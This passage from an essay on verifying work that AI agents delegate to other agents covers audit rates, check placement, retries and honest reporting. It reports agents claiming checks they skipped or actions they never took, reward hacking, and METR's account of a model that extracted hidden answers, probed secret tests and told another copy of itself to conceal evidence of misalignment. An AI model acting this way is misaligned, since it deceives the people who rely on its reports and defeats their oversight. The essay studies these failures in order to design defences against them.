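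Strict tests also reject good work. On BigCodeBench-Hard, VeriMAP cut false passes from 71.6 to 23.0 percent of all tasks, but false alarms rose from zero to 21.6 percent of tasks, which is more than half of the programs it got right. It ran about 17 tests per task and rejected a result if any test failed. If 17 tests each independently reject good work 1 percent of the time, together they reject it about 16 percent of the time. A planner that adds as many tests as it can may therefore do more harm than good.

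*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of several multi-agent systems into 14 types. Problems with task verification accounted for 21.3 percent of failures in the first version of the study and 23.5 percent in a later one. In some of these cases, the system stopped too early. The rest were split fairly evenly between checks that were missing or incomplete and checks that gave the wrong result. Writing a check into the plan may prevent missing or incomplete checks, but it doesn't make a faulty check more accurate.

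### How quickly branches multiply

A check that can pass, fail or return no answer gives a plan three ways to continue. If each led to a different plan with another such check, ten checks in a row would produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, paths. Writing them all out for a language model to follow would be impractical, and most would never be needed.

A plan needs few rules for handling failure if different failures lead to the same response. VeriMAP responds to every failed test by trying again and then making a new plan, so a chain of ten checks needs ten tests but only one rule for failure.

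But a single rule can't suit every step. Restarting a mathematics problem is harmless, but restarting after a payment could mean paying twice. The benchmarks that Xu and colleagues used contain no steps that are unsafe to repeat. A delegator can use one rule for steps it can safely repeat, but should write separate branches for the others.

### Checks that agents claim but never run

An agent can skip a check even when it is in the plan, and then claim to have done it. The instructions for one of Jia and colleagues' judges describe an agent that plans to verify something, skips the step, and then writes that it reached its answer "after careful examination". In another version, an agent working for a second agent includes verification in its plan, but finds some initial data and goes straight to its final answer.

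To audit such a claim, the judge looks for the tool call that would support it, then checks whether the call returned relevant data and whether the data support the claim. The judge also counts the sources, since an agent that consulted only one has not cross-referenced anything.

These instructions came from a program that automatically improves a judge's prompt. Jia and colleagues do not count how often agents claim to have done checks they skipped, but they do count departures from the plan in general. In the test set, human annotators had marked 281 errors in 59 runs of a research agent, and 65 of those errors (23 percent) involved a departure from the plan. Among the 129 most serious errors, 52 (40 percent) did.

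With handwritten instructions, a judge caught 89 percent of the departures the annotators had marked, but only 52 percent of its alarms matched a marked error. The true share of correct alarms is probably higher, because the judges also found real errors that the annotators had missed.

Users notice the same problem. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to find accounts of agents handling a task in ways the user did not expect. They found 6,623 such failures and sorted them into 23 kinds. Departures from the expected course of work, such as an agreed plan, accounted for 763 (11.5 percent). The wider group they belong to, failures to follow instructions or plans, accounted for 26.8 percent. In a further 10.3 percent, the agent reported actions it had not taken. One user found that an agent had left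 one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated them all.

These shares of complaints don't show how often each failure happens. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, the ranking had almost no relation to the ranking on Reddit. The users also rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the wider group fell from 31 to 21 percent of complaints. Agents may have become better at following plans, or other complaints may have increased.

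*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026), a small case study, re-examined ten fixes that agents in a working system said they had made to its code. Four of them failed a mechanical test that looked for the named piece of code and the place where the program calls it. Two of the failures came from naming the wrong location, so the agent may have made some of these fixes somewhere else. Ten claims from one system aren't enough to establish a failure rate, but they show that such an audit can take little effort.

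If the delegator wants proof that a check took place, the harness or the system that was read should keep the record, not the agent that had to run the check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent's log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's own record shows four from the same account. The log has a valid signature, and each entry is linked to the one before it to reveal tampering. The signature shows that the entries are authentic, but not that the log is complete. The gateway's record doesn't show who sent the fourth email either, because other people may use the account.

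### Choosing what to look at during the work

Sometimes nobody can know in advance which check will be useful. Suppose an agent asks a service to create an invoice and the request times out. The service may have created the invoice or rejected it, or the request may still be on its way. The best next step depends on what the agent sees, how long it has waited, and what else it has to finish before the deadline.

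Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, built a planner for such cases. It starts with the approved task, a description of what each service can do, and a finite list B of the states the world might be in. After taking action *a* and observing *o*, it works out the new list:

B′ = { f(s, a) : s is in B and obs(s, a) = o }

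Here f(s, a) is the state that results from taking action *a* in state *s*, and obs(s, a) is what the agent would then observe. The update removes states that don't fit the observation. It is like the belief update in a POMDP, except that it tracks only which states are possible. The planner also gives each state a weight, which it uses to choose among safe actions.

An action is safe only if it would cause no new violation, such as a duplicate invoice, in any state still on the list, however unlikely that state is. The planner looks ahead to compare the safe actions, which may include gathering evidence, waiting, trying again, continuing with another part of the task, undoing a step and handing over to a person.

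The list helps the agent avoid the common mistake of resending a request because a query found no invoice. The first request could still arrive, and the customer would then get two invoices. If the service guarantees that a request takes effect within ten minutes or not at all, and that the query reads current data, the agent can wait ten minutes and query again. If there is still no invoice, the first request can no longer take effect, and the agent can safely send a new one.

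In 37 simulated cases, the planner finished 28 tasks with enough evidence to certify them as complete. Three simpler strategies that also gathered evidence each matched that result. Looking ahead saved four units of simulated fees but took more computation, so it made little difference in these cases.

Zhu and colleagues also gave the planner's advice to two language models. The models proposed each action themselves, and the same safety filter applied whether or not they had advice. With a recommended next action, they finished 30 of 58 tasks with certification. With only the evidence and a prompt to use it, they finished 9. They also made fewer proposals with the advice, 272 compared with 399. These differences are large, but they don't show that the models needed a planner that looks ahead. Given the tie in the first test, it's quite plausible that advice from a simple rule would have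 worked equally well.

The planner also had a complete list of the ways a request could turn out and the possible delays, so the only uncertainty was which of these had happened. A delegator seldom has this information, and no such list exists for a delegate built from a language model.

Drawing on research into human organisations, Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that rigid verification suits stable environments, while very uncertain ones need people to step in as problems arise, not only at set points.

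### The bank-details plan, rewritten

With a proper check between the update and the payment, the delegator's plan could look like this:

| Part of the check | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| What to read | The supplier's record in the payment system, found with the supplier number from the original request |
| When to read it | After the second agent reports "done" and before the payment |
| What counts as a pass | The account number, bank code and subsidiary all match the supplier's letter |
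| Who runs it | The harness, which has permission to read the record and keeps the result where neither agent can change it |
| After a pass | The harness allows the payment |
| After a fail | The delegator sends the second agent the letter and the mismatch, and asks for one more update. After a second fail, it holds the payment and tells a person |
| After no answer | The harness waits ten minutes and reads the record again. If there is still no answer, it holds the payment and the delegator tells a person |

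The harness compares the record with the letter, not with the delegator's instructions, so that a mistake in the instructions doesn't also end up in the test. An agent may still have to extract the account number from the letter, and if so, a person or a second program should confirm it. If the check fails, the second agent gets new information, which makes it less likely to repeat the mistake. The plan may repeat the update, but it should never repeat the payment.

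Suppose each reading costs 2 and gets no answer one time in ten, independently of everything else. The harness needs 1.1 readings per check on average, which cost 2.2, and it gets no answer from either reading one time in a hundred. If the readings are otherwise perfect, the plan with a single attempt at the update is worth

−5 − 2.2 + 0.99 × 0.8 × 70 = 48.24

With a second attempt after a fail, it is worth

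48.24 + 0.99 × 0.2 × 48.24 = 57.8

The original plan was worth 37. These figures hold if the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the second attempt always failed, the new plan would still be worth 46.8.

The entry for no answer is a matter of judgment. Holding the payment is reasonable because the outage that blocks the reading may also have blocked the update, and if the probability that the record is right has fallen below 0.5, paying loses money on average. If the outage had nothing to do with the update, paying without a check is worth 42 on these numbers and holding is worth nothing, but readings fail so rarely that holding lowers the value of the whole plan by only about 0.5. If they failed more often, that loss would grow and the decision would need more thought.

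### Which checks belong in the plan

A check belongs in the plan if different results call for different next steps, or if the delegator has to reserve time, access or evidence for it. A check before an irreversible step usually meets both conditions. The plan should say what evidence the check will use, what counts as a pass, and what to do after each result, including when the check gives no answer.

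A check belongs in the harness if the same test and the same response apply to every call of a certain kind. Examples are rejecting a parameter that a service's documentation doesn't list and testing whether two counts add up to the total. Repeating these in every plan would make the plans longer and give the agent more chances to leave one out.

The harness should also run the plan's checks wherever a program can, as it does for the bank details. The plan then determines what happens after each result, and the agent can't skip a check or falsely claim to have run it. When what is useful to check depends on what has already happened, the plan can let the agent choose, as long as the harness blocks the irreversible step until the evidence is good enough.

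The catalog experiments described earlier are good evidence that a harness should enforce the result of a check. VeriMAP provides moderate evidence that tests written for a particular subtask are better than generic ones in programming and mathematics, and some evidence that they can be worse for questions that require searching. None of these experiments ran the same check both as a step in the plan and as part of the harness. The rule for which checks belong in the plan and which belong in the harness therefore rests mainly on the arguments about cost, access and branching, and a direct comparison could change it.

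## When the delegate gains by passing the check without doing the work

So far, we have assumed that the delegator can estimate the delegate's success rate from past jobs, and that checks can reveal failures but don't change how often they happen. This no longer holds if the delegate can save effort by skipping the work and thinks it can get away with it, because its success rate then depends on how often and how well the delegator checks.

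Suppose the delegator checks 50 updates in a row, finds them all correct, decides that the delegate is reliable, and stops checking. If the delegate did the work only because it expected a check, those 50 results are no evidence about the next 50 jobs. A random sample can mislead in the same way if the delegate can tell which jobs the delegator will check. Unlike honest misreporting, this kind of failure gets worse when the delegator checks less.

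### Partners and contractors

Grosz and Kraus developed the theory of SharedPlans for agents with a common goal, and it assumes that this problem does not arise. In their main example, Kate and Dan make dinner together, and each intends that the other succeed. Kate will not use their only lasagna pan for her appetizer if she knows that Dan needs it. Dan, who is already chopping onions for his sauce, will consider chopping one more for Kate if he expects that to save him work overall.

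When an agent contracts out part of a plan, it is committed to the contractor's success, but the contractor need not be committed to the plan's. If Dan hires Tony to make the noodles for a lasagna, Dan intends that Tony succeed, but Tony need not care whether the lasagna turns out well. In the supplier example, a partner that noticed the wrong subsidiary in its instructions would have a reason to tell the delegator, but a contractor paid for entering an account number might not.

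### Paying for results when effort is hidden

Kraus (1996), in *An overview of incentive contracting*, studies self-interested agents. A manager wants a contractor to work hard but cannot watch it, perhaps because the manager is busy with another task. Earlier systems such as the Contract Net protocol, in which agents bid for tasks, did not need incentives because their designers built all the agents to help one another. When agents are self-interested, the fee has to depend on what the manager observes, as Kraus (1994) pointed out in *Contracting Tasks in Multi-Agent Environments*.

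If effort alone determines the result, the manager can simply refuse to pay for anything less than the result it wants. Usually luck matters too. In one of Kraus's examples, a robot collects garbage for another company's robot and can choose how hard to work:

| Effort | Cost to the contractor | Chance of a result worth 8 | Chance of a result worth 10 | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 75% | 25% | 8.5 |
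| High | 2 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 9.75 |

The contractor accepts the job only if it expects to gain at least 1 after subtracting its effort. With a flat fee, it would choose low effort, since working harder would reduce its gain by 1. The manager would then do best to pay 2 and keep an average of 6.5. Kraus's contract instead pays 1.25 for the poorer result and 3.25 for the better one. The contractor gains an average of 1 from high effort and 0.75 from low effort, so it chooses high effort, and the manager keeps 6.75 whichever result occurs.

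The contract works because the manager can see the result. Kraus cites a proof that if the contractor is indifferent to risk, the manager gains nothing by also monitoring its effort. But if the task can fail without the manager noticing, the manager can pay only for a report or a passed check, and the contractor gains by producing whichever one earns the fee, even if the task failed.

Kraus's method for repeated jobs has the same weakness. The manager adds up the results of many jobs and severely punishes the contractor if the total falls too far below what proper effort should have produced. With a well-chosen threshold, the manager will rarely punish a contractor that works properly and will eventually catch one that doesn't. But a manager that counted silent failures as successes would have no reason to punish anyone.

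### How many jobs to audit

When checking results takes effort, a delegator can audit a random share of jobs and penalise the delegate for skipped work. Suppose the delegate earns a fee of 10 per job and saves 4 by skipping the work. If an audit catches the delegate skipping, it loses the fee and pays a penalty of 10.

Let *a* be the share of jobs that the delegator audits and *d* the probability that an audit detects skipped work. Skipping then costs the delegate an average of 20*ad*, so the delegate does better to work if

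20ad > 4

If audits never miss, the delegator needs to audit one job in five. (At exactly one in five, the delegate gains equally from working and skipping, so the true minimum is slightly higher.) Weaker audits have to be more frequent:

| Quality of the audit and size of the penalty | Share of jobs to audit |
|---|---|
| Never misses | 20% |
| Catches 70% of skipped work | 29% |
| Catches 70%, and wrongly rejects 10% of good work | 33% |
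| Catches 70%, with no penalty beyond the lost fee | 57% |
| Catches less than 20% | Even auditing every job is not enough |

False alarms weaken the deterrent because they punish the delegate even when it does the work. When one third of jobs are audited, false alarms cost an honest delegate an average of 0.67 per job, so it may demand a higher fee or refuse the job. Penalising honest failures has a similar effect. If careful work still fails one time in five and the delegate is penalised for every failure, even perfect audits have to cover 25 percent of jobs.

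A larger penalty allows fewer audits. If the penalty were 90 instead of 10, perfect audits of 4 percent of jobs would be enough, but only if the delegate had 90 to lose. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that the delegate deposit a bond before it starts work.

The delegate must not know in advance which jobs the delegator will audit, so the delegator should choose them after the work is finished. This means asking, on every job, for the evidence an audit would need. Random audits still leave most honest failures undiscovered. In the supplier example, auditing a fifth of the jobs might stop the second agent from skipping work but would miss four in five of its honest mistakes.

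### Why the delegator is tempted to stop auditing

If the audits deter the delegate from ever skipping a job, they never find skipped work. Leaving honest mistakes aside, each audit then gives the delegator no useful information, so the delegator should cancel it. But a delegate that expects the audit to be cancelled will go back to skipping jobs.

Suppose an audit costs 2 and never misses, and catching a skipped job saves the delegator 70. A delegator that decides job by job will audit only if it believes the delegate skips at least one job in 35, since 70/35 = 2. With the fee and penalty above, if the delegate skips one job in 35 and the delegator audits one in five, neither can gain by changing its behaviour. Skipping then costs the delegator an average of at least 2 per job, the same as if it never audited. If it could commit to auditing slightly more than one job in five, the delegate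 would have no reason to skip any, and the delegator would pay only about 0.4 per job for audits.

A manager's threat is not credible if the manager would gain by not carrying it out, so Kraus looks for strategies that remain in each agent's interest at every stage. Some of Kraus's contracts give a contractor an incentive to reveal private information. The manager must bind itself to these contracts in advance, because it would often gain by renegotiating once it has the information.

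A delegating agent can commit itself to auditing by having the harness audit randomly chosen jobs and not let the agent cancel the audits. Whoever sets the audit rate should compare policies by their effect on all jobs, because most of the benefit comes from jobs that are never audited.

### What carries over to a language model

A language model usually has no fee to lose, so the figure of one job in five does not apply to it directly. There is also little reason to expect that threatening it with a fine would have the calculated effect. Tomašev and colleagues say that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that training can still put them in conflict with the user's aims. If the reward imperfectly measures what the designers want, a system may learn to score highly without doing what they intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

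Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 20 percent of the time during training, while a shortcut fools the grader 30 percent of the time. Training that rewards only a pass will favour the shortcut. The model may keep this habit when it works for a delegator that has no influence over its training and gives it no reward. Delegating only subtasks with a precise test, as in contract-first decomposition, does not remove the danger, because a precise test also gives the delegate a precise target for a shortcut.

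Money matters again if another company runs the delegate, because that company can lose fees and can change the model or its instructions in response. Tomašev and colleagues expect conflicts of interest to become much more important once agents act for different people and organisations.

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found evidence that a model's apparent success can differ greatly from its real success. It was trying to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a task would take a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

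METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. It also hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness, and the result depended heavily on how it scored those runs:

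| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tests. The figures also do not measure how often the model would cheat in ordinary work, since METR believes the prompts and task wording can affect the rate. Still, a delegator relying only on the test score would have greatly overestimated what the model achieved within the rules.

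The exploits in intermediate submissions suggest a risk in letting a delegate retry after a failed check, because the delegate may learn about the test as well as the task from each attempt. A delegator can reduce this risk by keeping a final check that gives the delegate no feedback and uses evidence from a source the delegate cannot change.

A fall in detected cheating does not necessarily mean that a model is cheating less. METR regards it as a good sign that OpenAI found and shared incidents of misbehaviour, and says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. Similarly, a delegator whose audits stop finding skipped work needs a different kind of audit, not just more of the same, to tell whether the delegate has improved or has learned to evade the audits.

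### When the delegate delegates in turn

Suppose agent A delegates a task to B, and B passes part of it to C. Tomašev and colleagues point out that A may be unable to monitor C directly. A has no contract with C, the two may use different monitoring systems, and B may not want A to know who C is. The researchers propose that B check C's work, sign a short report on it and send the report to A. A then has to verify B's own work and decide whether B checked C's work properly.

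B's certificate is worth only as much as the checking behind it. Suppose C's work is good 80 percent of the time and B's check has the error rates used earlier, 30 percent false passes and 10 percent false alarms. If B sometimes signs without running the check, the probability that certified work is good falls:

| Share of jobs on which B runs the check | Probability that certified work is good |
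|---|---|
| All | 92% |
| Half | 85% |
| None | 80% |

B's signature is equally valid whether or not B checked C's work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring process. Certification could show that B is able to check C's work, but B may still skip the check on a particular job to save effort.

A can audit B by rechecking some of the work B has certified, but this gives weak evidence of whether B ran the checks. Five certified jobs in a row will all be good 67 percent of the time if B always checks and 33 percent of the time if it never does. A learns more by giving B jobs A knows to be faulty, provided B can't recognise them as tests. B will pass five of these in a row only about 0.2 percent of the time if it runs the check, but every time if it never does.

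B's certificate is weaker if B and C are copies of the same model. Besides making the same mistakes, they may cover for each other. METR reports that the incidents OpenAI disclosed included attempts by a model to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

In Tomašev and colleagues' framework, liability follows the contracts. If C's mistake causes A a loss, A claims against B, which cannot excuse itself by blaming its subcontractor, and B then claims against C. This gives B a reason to check C's work, but only up to the amount B can lose. Suppose C fails one time in five and each unnoticed failure costs A 70. If B must repay the full loss, it will spend up to 14 on a perfect check. If B can lose only 20, it will spend no more than 4, so it will sign without running a check that costs 5.

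A also has to discover the failure in time. Under the proposed contracts, the work counts as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a set period and posts a bond matching the delegate's. A panel of human experts or AI agents settles disputes that a program can't. In the supplier example, the complaint about the unpaid invoice arrives after about a month, so a one-week challenge period would have ended. The delegate would keep its fee and bond, though its reputation could still suffer. Reputation is also an imperfect guide, since an agent can build a good record by accepting only easy jobs.

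In long delegation chains, it can become unclear who is responsible. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. An AI agent with no assets can't meet that liability, so a company or person would have to. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against adding people to a chain just to take the blame for outcomes they cannot control. Even full compensation cannot undo some losses, so liability does not replace A's own check before an irreversible step.

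## Acting when no check is available

A delegator may be unable to check because it lacks permission to open the supplier's record or because the evidence is gone, or the check may cost more than the 14 it could save. Without a check, delegating the update and then paying is worth 37, but the delegator can often do better by changing the rest of the plan.

### Splitting the task or doing it oneself

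A delegator that cannot check a whole task may be able to check part of it, which is the idea behind contract-first decomposition. Suppose it splits the update into finding the right record and changing the number, and can check only the first part. If each part causes half of the failures and the delegator stops when it finds that the record is wrong, the plan is worth −5 + 0.8 × 70 − 0.1 × 70 = 44, before subtracting anything for the partial check.

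When an agent can check only part of a subtask, the part left unchecked is often the hard part. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) advises scientists who delegate research to agents to pause after a literature search and ask whether the papers are real and whether important ones are missing. A program can confirm that a paper exists, but finding out what the search missed may require repeating the search.

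The delegator can also do the task itself. In the earlier example, this cost 20 and succeeded with probability 0.95, and the plan was worth 46.5 because the delegator could see any failure. If it could not see failures, the plan would still be worth 43. Tomašev and colleagues suggest direct execution for short, predictable tasks with little at stake, since the overhead of delegating them may exceed their value. But the delegator may lack the skill or access to do the task, and if it has misread the supplier's letter, it will make the same mistake when it does the task itself.

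### Repeating the work blindly

Asking for the update again costs 5 and does no harm. The payment now goes to the old account only if both attempts fail. If they fail independently, that has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the plan is worth

−10 − 30 + 0.96 × 100 − 0.04 × 40 = 54.4

A third attempt would cost another 5 and prevent failures worth only about 4.5, so the delegator should stop at two.

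Now suppose that half of the failures have a cause common to both attempts, such as an ambiguous request. This cause is present with probability 0.1, and then both attempts fail. When it is absent, each attempt fails independently with some probability *q*. A single attempt still fails 20 percent of the time, so 0.1 + 0.9*q* = 0.2 and *q* is 1/9. Both attempts therefore fail with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 0.111, and the plan is worth

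−10 − 30 + 0.889 × 100 − 0.111 × 40 = 44.4

| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that both attempts fail | Plan value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54.4 |
| Half | 11.1% | 44.4 |
| All | 20% | 32.0 |

If the share is above about 40 percent, the delegator does better to make the update itself, at 46.5. Above about 81 percent, the second attempt isn't worth the 5 it takes.

Different coding agents often fail on the same requests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested several models on chains of 20 requests. When two models both failed in a chain, they first failed on the same request in 44.6 percent of cases, compared with the 5.4 percent expected if the positions were independent. Retrying with a different model may therefore help less than a delegator would hope.

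Each model also attempted every chain eight times. A single attempt succeeded on 39 to 67 percent of chains, depending on the model, and at least one of the eight succeeded on 60 to 84 percent. If all chains had been equally hard and the attempts independent, even a model with a 39 percent success rate would have completed 98 percent of them at least once. Every attempt by every model failed on 19 of the chains.

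Those gains also depended on a test that could identify the successful attempt. Without one, a delegator would have eight versions of the code and no way to choose between them. Repetition works for the bank details because one success is enough and a failed attempt leaves the record unchanged. If a failed attempt could overwrite the new account number with a wrong one, the last attempt would decide the outcome, and the record would be right 80 percent of the time no matter how often the delegator asked.

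A retry should start afresh where possible, because a failed attempt left in the model's input can influence the next one. In an example from *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a very small model called a file-writing tool with a faulty argument, saw the error, and made exactly the same call four more times. Those failures produced visible errors, and larger models may handle them better.

For a chain of *k* steps with *r* independent tries at each, *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives the probability of success as

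[1 − (1 − p)ʳ]ᵏ

where *p* is the chance that one try succeeds. If *p* is 0.8, a ten-step chain succeeds 11 percent of the time with one try per step, 66 percent with two and 92 percent with three. A fixed budget spoils this quickly. Twenty tries allow two per step in a ten-step chain but only one per step in a twenty-step chain, which then succeeds about 1 percent of the time.

Repeating the payment is another matter. Suppose the payment system doesn't reply, and the delegator believes with probability 0.9 that the money was sent. A second payment would cost 30. It would gain 100 if the first had failed, but otherwise cause damage of 40, because someone would have to recover the extra money. Sending it is worth

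−30 + 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 40 = −56

The delegator should pay again only if the first payment probably failed. If the sender attaches a reference number, some systems will ignore a second request with the same number, which makes a repeat harmless.

### Why voting gets more expensive in long chains

When attempts produce answers instead of changes to a record, the delegator has to pick one, and without a check it can only go by how often each answer appears. Zhao and colleagues prove that this requires more samples per step as a chain gets longer. Let *n* be the number of steps, δ the failure probability the delegator will accept for the whole chain, and γ the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong one. For some tasks, any strategy that relies on sampling alone needs an average of at least

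n / (4γ²) × ln(n / (8δ))

model calls. Taking the most common answer at each step needs only a constant multiple of this, as long as the number of possible wrong answers is limited.

The number of votes needed per step grows with the logarithm of the chain's length because each extra vote cuts the chance of a wrong majority by a roughly constant factor. For a chain of n steps to fail with probability at most δ, each step can go wrong with probability of only about δ/n. Making the chain ten times longer therefore requires a tenfold lower error probability at each step, which takes a roughly fixed number of extra votes per step.

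Suppose each sample is right 75 percent of the time, there is only one wrong answer, and the delegator accepts a 10 percent failure rate for the chain:

| Steps in the chain | Votes needed per step | Total calls with voting | Average calls with a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21 | 336 | 21 |
| 160 | 37 | 5,920 | 213 |
| 1,600 | 51 | 81,600 | 2,133 |

If the delegator used only 21 votes per step in the 160-step chain, it would fail 64 percent of the time. With a perfect check, it repeats each step until an attempt passes, which takes an average of 1.33 calls per step regardless of the chain's length. It must also run a check after every call, so the saving depends on the resources each check uses. A delegator that stops voting once the result is clear can do better than the fixed vote counts in the table, but the theorem shows that the votes it needs per step still grow logarithmically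 with the length of the chain.

To prove the lower bound, Zhao and colleagues construct a tree of choices. At every fork one branch is preferred, and a call to the model names it with probability ½ + γ/2. This also holds at the forks after a wrong branch, and the branches never rejoin. An agent can therefore go wrong at the second of sixteen forks, get clear majorities at the remaining fourteen, and finish in the wrong place without having seen anything unusual.

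The proof assumes that repeated samples at a fork are independent and favour the right answer. It also assumes that the agent samples only at its current step, receives no signal of correctness, and never revises earlier steps. If a shared misunderstanding makes a wrong answer the most common one among the samples, more votes make the agent more likely to choose it.

Errors may be easier to detect in real tasks than in this tree, which is designed to hide them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues cite a study of repeated runs in which a tool call that departed from the usual course was associated with a 22.7-point rise in departures at the next call. Wrong turns may therefore be detectable from later behaviour. But agents rarely caught their own errors in 2,518 runs from another study the paper cites.

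### Later steps that work either way

A delegator can apply the idea behind conformant plans to a single step by choosing a step that works whether or not the subtask succeeded. For example, it could copy the account number from the supplier's letter into the payment request, so that the payment no longer depends on the record.

After the second agent reports "done", an ordinary payment is worth 42. A payment certain to reach the right account is worth 100 minus its cost, so the delegator can spend up to 58 on it before it becomes worth less than an ordinary payment. That limit is 28 more than an ordinary payment costs, because certainty avoids an average loss of 0.2 × (100 + 40) = 28 from missing the goal and causing damage.

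The same approach can help when an archive search for contracts that renew automatically returns "none found". The delegator can notify every supplier that the company does not want automatic renewal. The notices work whether or not the search missed a contract, but they may upset suppliers the company wants to keep. A step that is safe whatever the facts are often has more drawbacks or achieves less than one chosen with full knowledge, and sometimes no such step exists. If the delegator does find a safe step, it should also ask whether it still needs the subtask. For example, if it can pay an invoice using the letter, it needs the updated record only for future invoices.

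### Waiting, abstaining or going on

Delaying an irreversible step is useful if information is likely to arrive in the meantime. Suppose the payment can wait two weeks at a cost of 6, and colleagues who use the supplier's record would notice half of all failed updates by then. Waiting is then worth −5 + 0.8 × 70 − 0.1 × 70 − 6 = 38, slightly more than paying immediately. If nobody is going to look at the record, waiting loses 6. During the delay, the delegator can do work that doesn't depend on the update.

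Abstaining prevents the damage but also gives up the benefit. In the supplier example, it is the better choice only if the delegator's belief is below 0.5. That threshold assumes that leaving the invoice unpaid does no harm. If the company would lose a delivery worth 60 by not paying, and would also lose it by paying the old account, the threshold falls to 0.35.

The remaining option is to proceed and label the result as unverified. This suits drafts and analyses, because the reader may have evidence the agent lacks and can decide before acting. A label is much less useful for a payment that has already gone out. If an early warning halved the damage from a misdirected payment, the plan would be worth 41 instead of 37.

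Labels also have to remain in place at the next handover. In the catalog experiments, most models that received a warning about a count still reported the count. If a later step could do harm, the harness should hold that step until someone has dealt with the label.

### Whether to delegate what nobody can verify

Tomašev and colleagues propose a strict rule that an agent delegate only what it can verify precisely. The alternative is to delegate whenever the expected value is positive and no better plan is available. The two rules lead to different decisions on tasks that look worthwhile but have no practical check.

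The first argument for the strict rule is that the delegator may have no sound basis for the numbers that expected value requires. If it can never find out whether past reports of "done" were true, its estimate of 0.8 is a guess that experience cannot correct. A delegate that gains by skipping work also has no reason to do a task whose result nobody will examine. And as Zhao and colleagues' tree shows, voting among attempts can use a lot of computation without ever exposing an early mistake.

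Harm to other people strengthens this case. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that firms will find it rational to use AI agents whose work they can't afford to verify, since the firms keep the gains while others bear part of the risk. Suppose a payment to the old account costs the supplier 200 that the company never has to repay. The plan is still worth 37 to the company, but after subtracting the supplier's expected loss, its total value is 37 − 0.2 × 200 = −3.

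The same model also explains why verification can cost more than it is worth. Catalini and colleagues write the cost of having a person verify a task as

expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience

Finding out whether work succeeded can take anywhere from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture investment. Until then, someone remains responsible for any error nobody has found. More experienced experts can judge sooner, but verification gets more expensive if their wages rise faster than their speed. Verification is affordable only if it costs less than the most anyone would pay for it, which depends on the value of the task. Catalini and colleagues warn that using one AI system to check another, which looks cheaper, can create false confidence if the systems share blind spots. Their argument is a theoretical model of the whole economy, and they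 do not measure these costs for particular tasks.

For an individual delegator, the strongest argument against the strict rule is that it would forbid some delegation that is worthwhile even without a check. The unchecked supplier payment is worth 37 on average, and adding a check that cost 20 would make the plan worse. Feng and Liu argue that in research, the tasks most worth delegating are also the hardest to verify. They say reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer first has to reconstruct the author's reasoning. Their argument is about human researchers, and they do not test it. An AI delegator may read code much faster, but it still has to work out what the code should do.

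Delegating open-ended research can also be worthwhile even when most attempts fail. Suppose an agent charges 5 to suggest an explanation for a puzzling result, and following it up costs 10. If one suggestion in ten leads to a discovery worth 200, each delegation gains 20 − 15 = 5 on average, even though nobody can tell in advance which nine in ten suggestions will fail. Tomašev and colleagues also allow for such work, saying elsewhere in their framework that hard-to-verify tasks need either highly trusted delegates or expensive oversight.

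Expected value is the better principle, since a rule that ignores the stakes will reject good plans along with bad ones. But it relies on an estimate of the chance of success, and how good that estimate must be depends on the damage a failure would do. With no damage, the unchecked supplier plan breaks even when "done" is true 35 percent of the time. With damage of 40, it needs 54 percent, and with damage of 1,000, it needs 94 percent. If eight of ten past reports were true, the 95 percent interval for that rate runs from 44 to 97 percent. That is enough evidence to justify the plan when failure does no damage, but it leaves some doubt when the damage is 40 and is far too weak when the damage is 1,000. The strict rule is therefore a sensible default when a failure would be very damaging, irreversible or borne by someone else.

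A delegator that cannot check a result can sometimes still improve its estimate of whether the result is correct. Before it delegates the archive search, it could add copies of ten contracts that contain the clause. If the second agent finds only six, the delegator has little reason to trust its report of "none found" for the rest of the archive. Finding all ten is encouraging, although the planted contracts may be easier to find than the real ones.

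### What to tell the user

A user who reads "the supplier has been paid" will reasonably assume that the money went to the right account. If the delegator paid without checking the update, an honest report has to separate what it did from what another agent told it, and say what depends on the difference:

| Part of the report | Entry for the supplier payment |
|---|---|
| What was done | I sent one payment for the invoice, and the payment system confirmed that it had left the company's account |
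| What was only reported as done | The second agent reported that it had updated the supplier's bank details. I could not open the record to confirm this |
| What rests on it | The payment went to whichever account was in the record. If the update failed, the money went to the old account |
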